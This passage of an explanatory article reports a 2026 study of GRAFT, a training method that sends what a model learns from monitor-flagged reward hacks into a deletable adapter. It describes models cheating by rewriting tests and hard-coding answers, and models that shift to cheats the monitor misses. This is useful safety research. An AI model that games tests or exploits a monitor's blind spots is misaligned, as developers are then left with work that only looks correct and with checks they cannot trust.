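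Unflagged cheats may also cause smaller updates, because training on an action changes a network less when the network was already likely to take it. In a simple choice between cheating and not cheating, the update from one cheat is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of cheating. If the removable adapter has raised p from 5% to 95%, that update is 19 times smaller. This works only if learning the flagged cheats also makes the unflagged ones more likely.

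Finally, the removable adapter may absorb most of each update. If it already has something like a general tendency to look for ways around the test, training on an unflagged cheat may strengthen that tendency instead of creating a new one in the other adapter. The researchers call their evidence for this weak.

### Arithmetic puzzles with an editable test

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine numbers to reach a target, such as 98 from 44, 19 and 35. It could also edit the file that checked its answer. The monitor detected tests rewritten to pass trivially but missed other ways of cheating.

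The original model solved 60.2% of puzzles when cheating was impossible, and cheated on 4.7% when it was possible. After GRAFT, it solved 79.2% and cheated on 1.6%, averaged over eight training runs. Among the models trained by other methods, a developer who saw only rewards and flags would choose one trained with a penalty, which cheated on 28% of attempts.

During GRAFT's training on these puzzles, the model did not develop ways of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. The first explanation therefore accounts for much of the low cheating rate here, and the rate is little evidence of whether deletion removes unflagged cheating that the model has already learned.

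In a more informative test, the researchers gave the models trained on the puzzles problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. Here a model could also cheat by hard-coding the expected answers, which the puzzles had not allowed.

| Model | Hidden tests passed | Test rewritten to pass trivially | Answers hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| No intervention | 19.5% | 19.2% | 31.2% |
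| Penalty | 25.5% | 0.4% | 28.8% |
| GRAFT, both adapters | 27.2% | 3.2% | 30.8% |
| GRAFT, after removal | 31.3% | 0.1% | 7.6% |

The penalty almost eliminated the kind of cheating the monitor could recognise but left hard-coding nearly as common as with no intervention. Deleting GRAFT's adapter reduced both kinds of cheating, even though the model had never practised hard-coding on the puzzles. This is good evidence that the adapter had learned something more general than one way to cheat.

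The effect depended on how the researchers presented the problems. In four of five other formats, the model with both adapters cheated about as often as the original model, so deletion had little cheating to remove. Deletion also lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points in those formats.

GRAFT's advantage over other methods also depended on the task. When the researchers made cheating possible on only half of the puzzles, every method reached about the same performance. Inoculation prompting also did as well as GRAFT on cheating. In this simpler method, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable or expected, then drop the instruction at deployment.

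### Six small tasks with known blind spots

The researchers also trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, on six simple tasks. In one, the model answers questions about cities, and a faulty reward gives higher scores to answers with filler words such as "indeed" and "actually". The monitor flags an answer only if it contains "indeed".

Penalising or discarding flagged answers led the model to cheat almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect. With GRAFT, the model didn't shift this way during training. In some tasks it cheated in both detectable and undetectable ways throughout, so the adapter that would be kept could easily have learned the undetectable kind. After deletion, the model still cheated less than with any other method, though it often did worse at the task than the penalised model.

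One reason is that GRAFT still rewards cheats. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model learned to cheat on every attempt. This left no honest attempts to learn from, and the penalty did slightly better than GRAFT. Some useful skill may also end up in the adapter that the engineers delete.

Without the anchor updates, performance fell to nearly zero in two tasks and below the original model's in a third. The researchers couldn't easily find separate tasks that were free of cheating, so they ran the anchor updates on the same tasks with a penalty for flagged answers. The adapter they kept therefore had some exposure to the monitor.

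### Missed flags, false flags and a reversed monitor

To test the effect of missed cheats, the researchers made the monitor overlook a random 50%, 75% or 90% of those it could normally detect. GRAFT led to less cheating than the penalty at all three rates, and often reduced cheating substantially even at 90%.

They report no matching test for false flags. In principle, when an honest attempt is falsely flagged, what the model learns from it goes into the removable adapter and is lost when the adapter is deleted. That should waste good training data without teaching the model to avoid honest work, which a penalty could do. But if the monitor repeatedly misflags one type of solution, deleting the adapter might still remove a whole skill.

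Swapping which cheats a monitor can and can't detect is a harder test than having it miss cheats at random. GRAFT still worked after the swap in two of the small tasks, but in an addition task the final model cheated about 60% of the time. The original monitor in that task could detect about 81% of the untrained model's cheats, so the swapped one may have caught as few as 19%. However, GRAFT worked in a task about household objects where the monitor could detect only about 20% at the start. The starting share therefore can't fully explain the failure, and a developer who doesn't know the monitor's blind spots would have trouble predicting whether GRAFT would work.

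### Copying transcripts that contain cheating

The largest experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B learned from transcripts of stronger models working on programming tasks. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those as flagged. They then tested the trained model on 99 new tasks.

When a prompt told the model to look for ways round the tests, the GRAFT model never cheated. The original model cheated on about 30% of tasks, as did a model trained only on transcripts without cheating. A version with two adapters but no routing cheated on about 80%. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring an explicit instruction isn't necessarily desirable, so this tests how thoroughly the tendency was removed rather than whether the model behaves well.

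Without that prompt, the benefit was unclear. Models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. This included the version without routing, which solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run. Because the labels were random, the experiment tested a monitor that misses many cheats, not one with a consistent blind spot.

### Whether different cheats share a mechanism

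When the monitor never flags a kind of cheating, deletion can remove it only if that cheating depends on something the model also learned from flagged cheats. The LeetCode result supports this for two methods of beating a programming test. The addition task shows that deletion can fail even when the two forms of cheating differ only in which filler words they use.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. A shared signal would make a shared mechanism more plausible, but the same signal could accompany several separate mechanisms. In the biography task, a probe detected 68% of the cheating in its own training data but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged in reinforcement learning, so at least that probe had not picked up a signal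 common to both.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) say in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their experiments are "limited to small models and simple monitors". The reinforcement learning used models of at most 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single response, and monitors that followed simple written rules. None of the monitors was a language model, though a developer would probably use one. The researchers also chose tasks and monitors for which penalties were known to fail, so the comparison doesn't show how often penalties fail in practice.

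GRAFT also lets the model cheat throughout training, which is tolerable for puzzles but dangerous for an agent with real access to other systems. Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors use some for penalties and others for routing, depending on how harmful it would be for the model to learn to evade each one.
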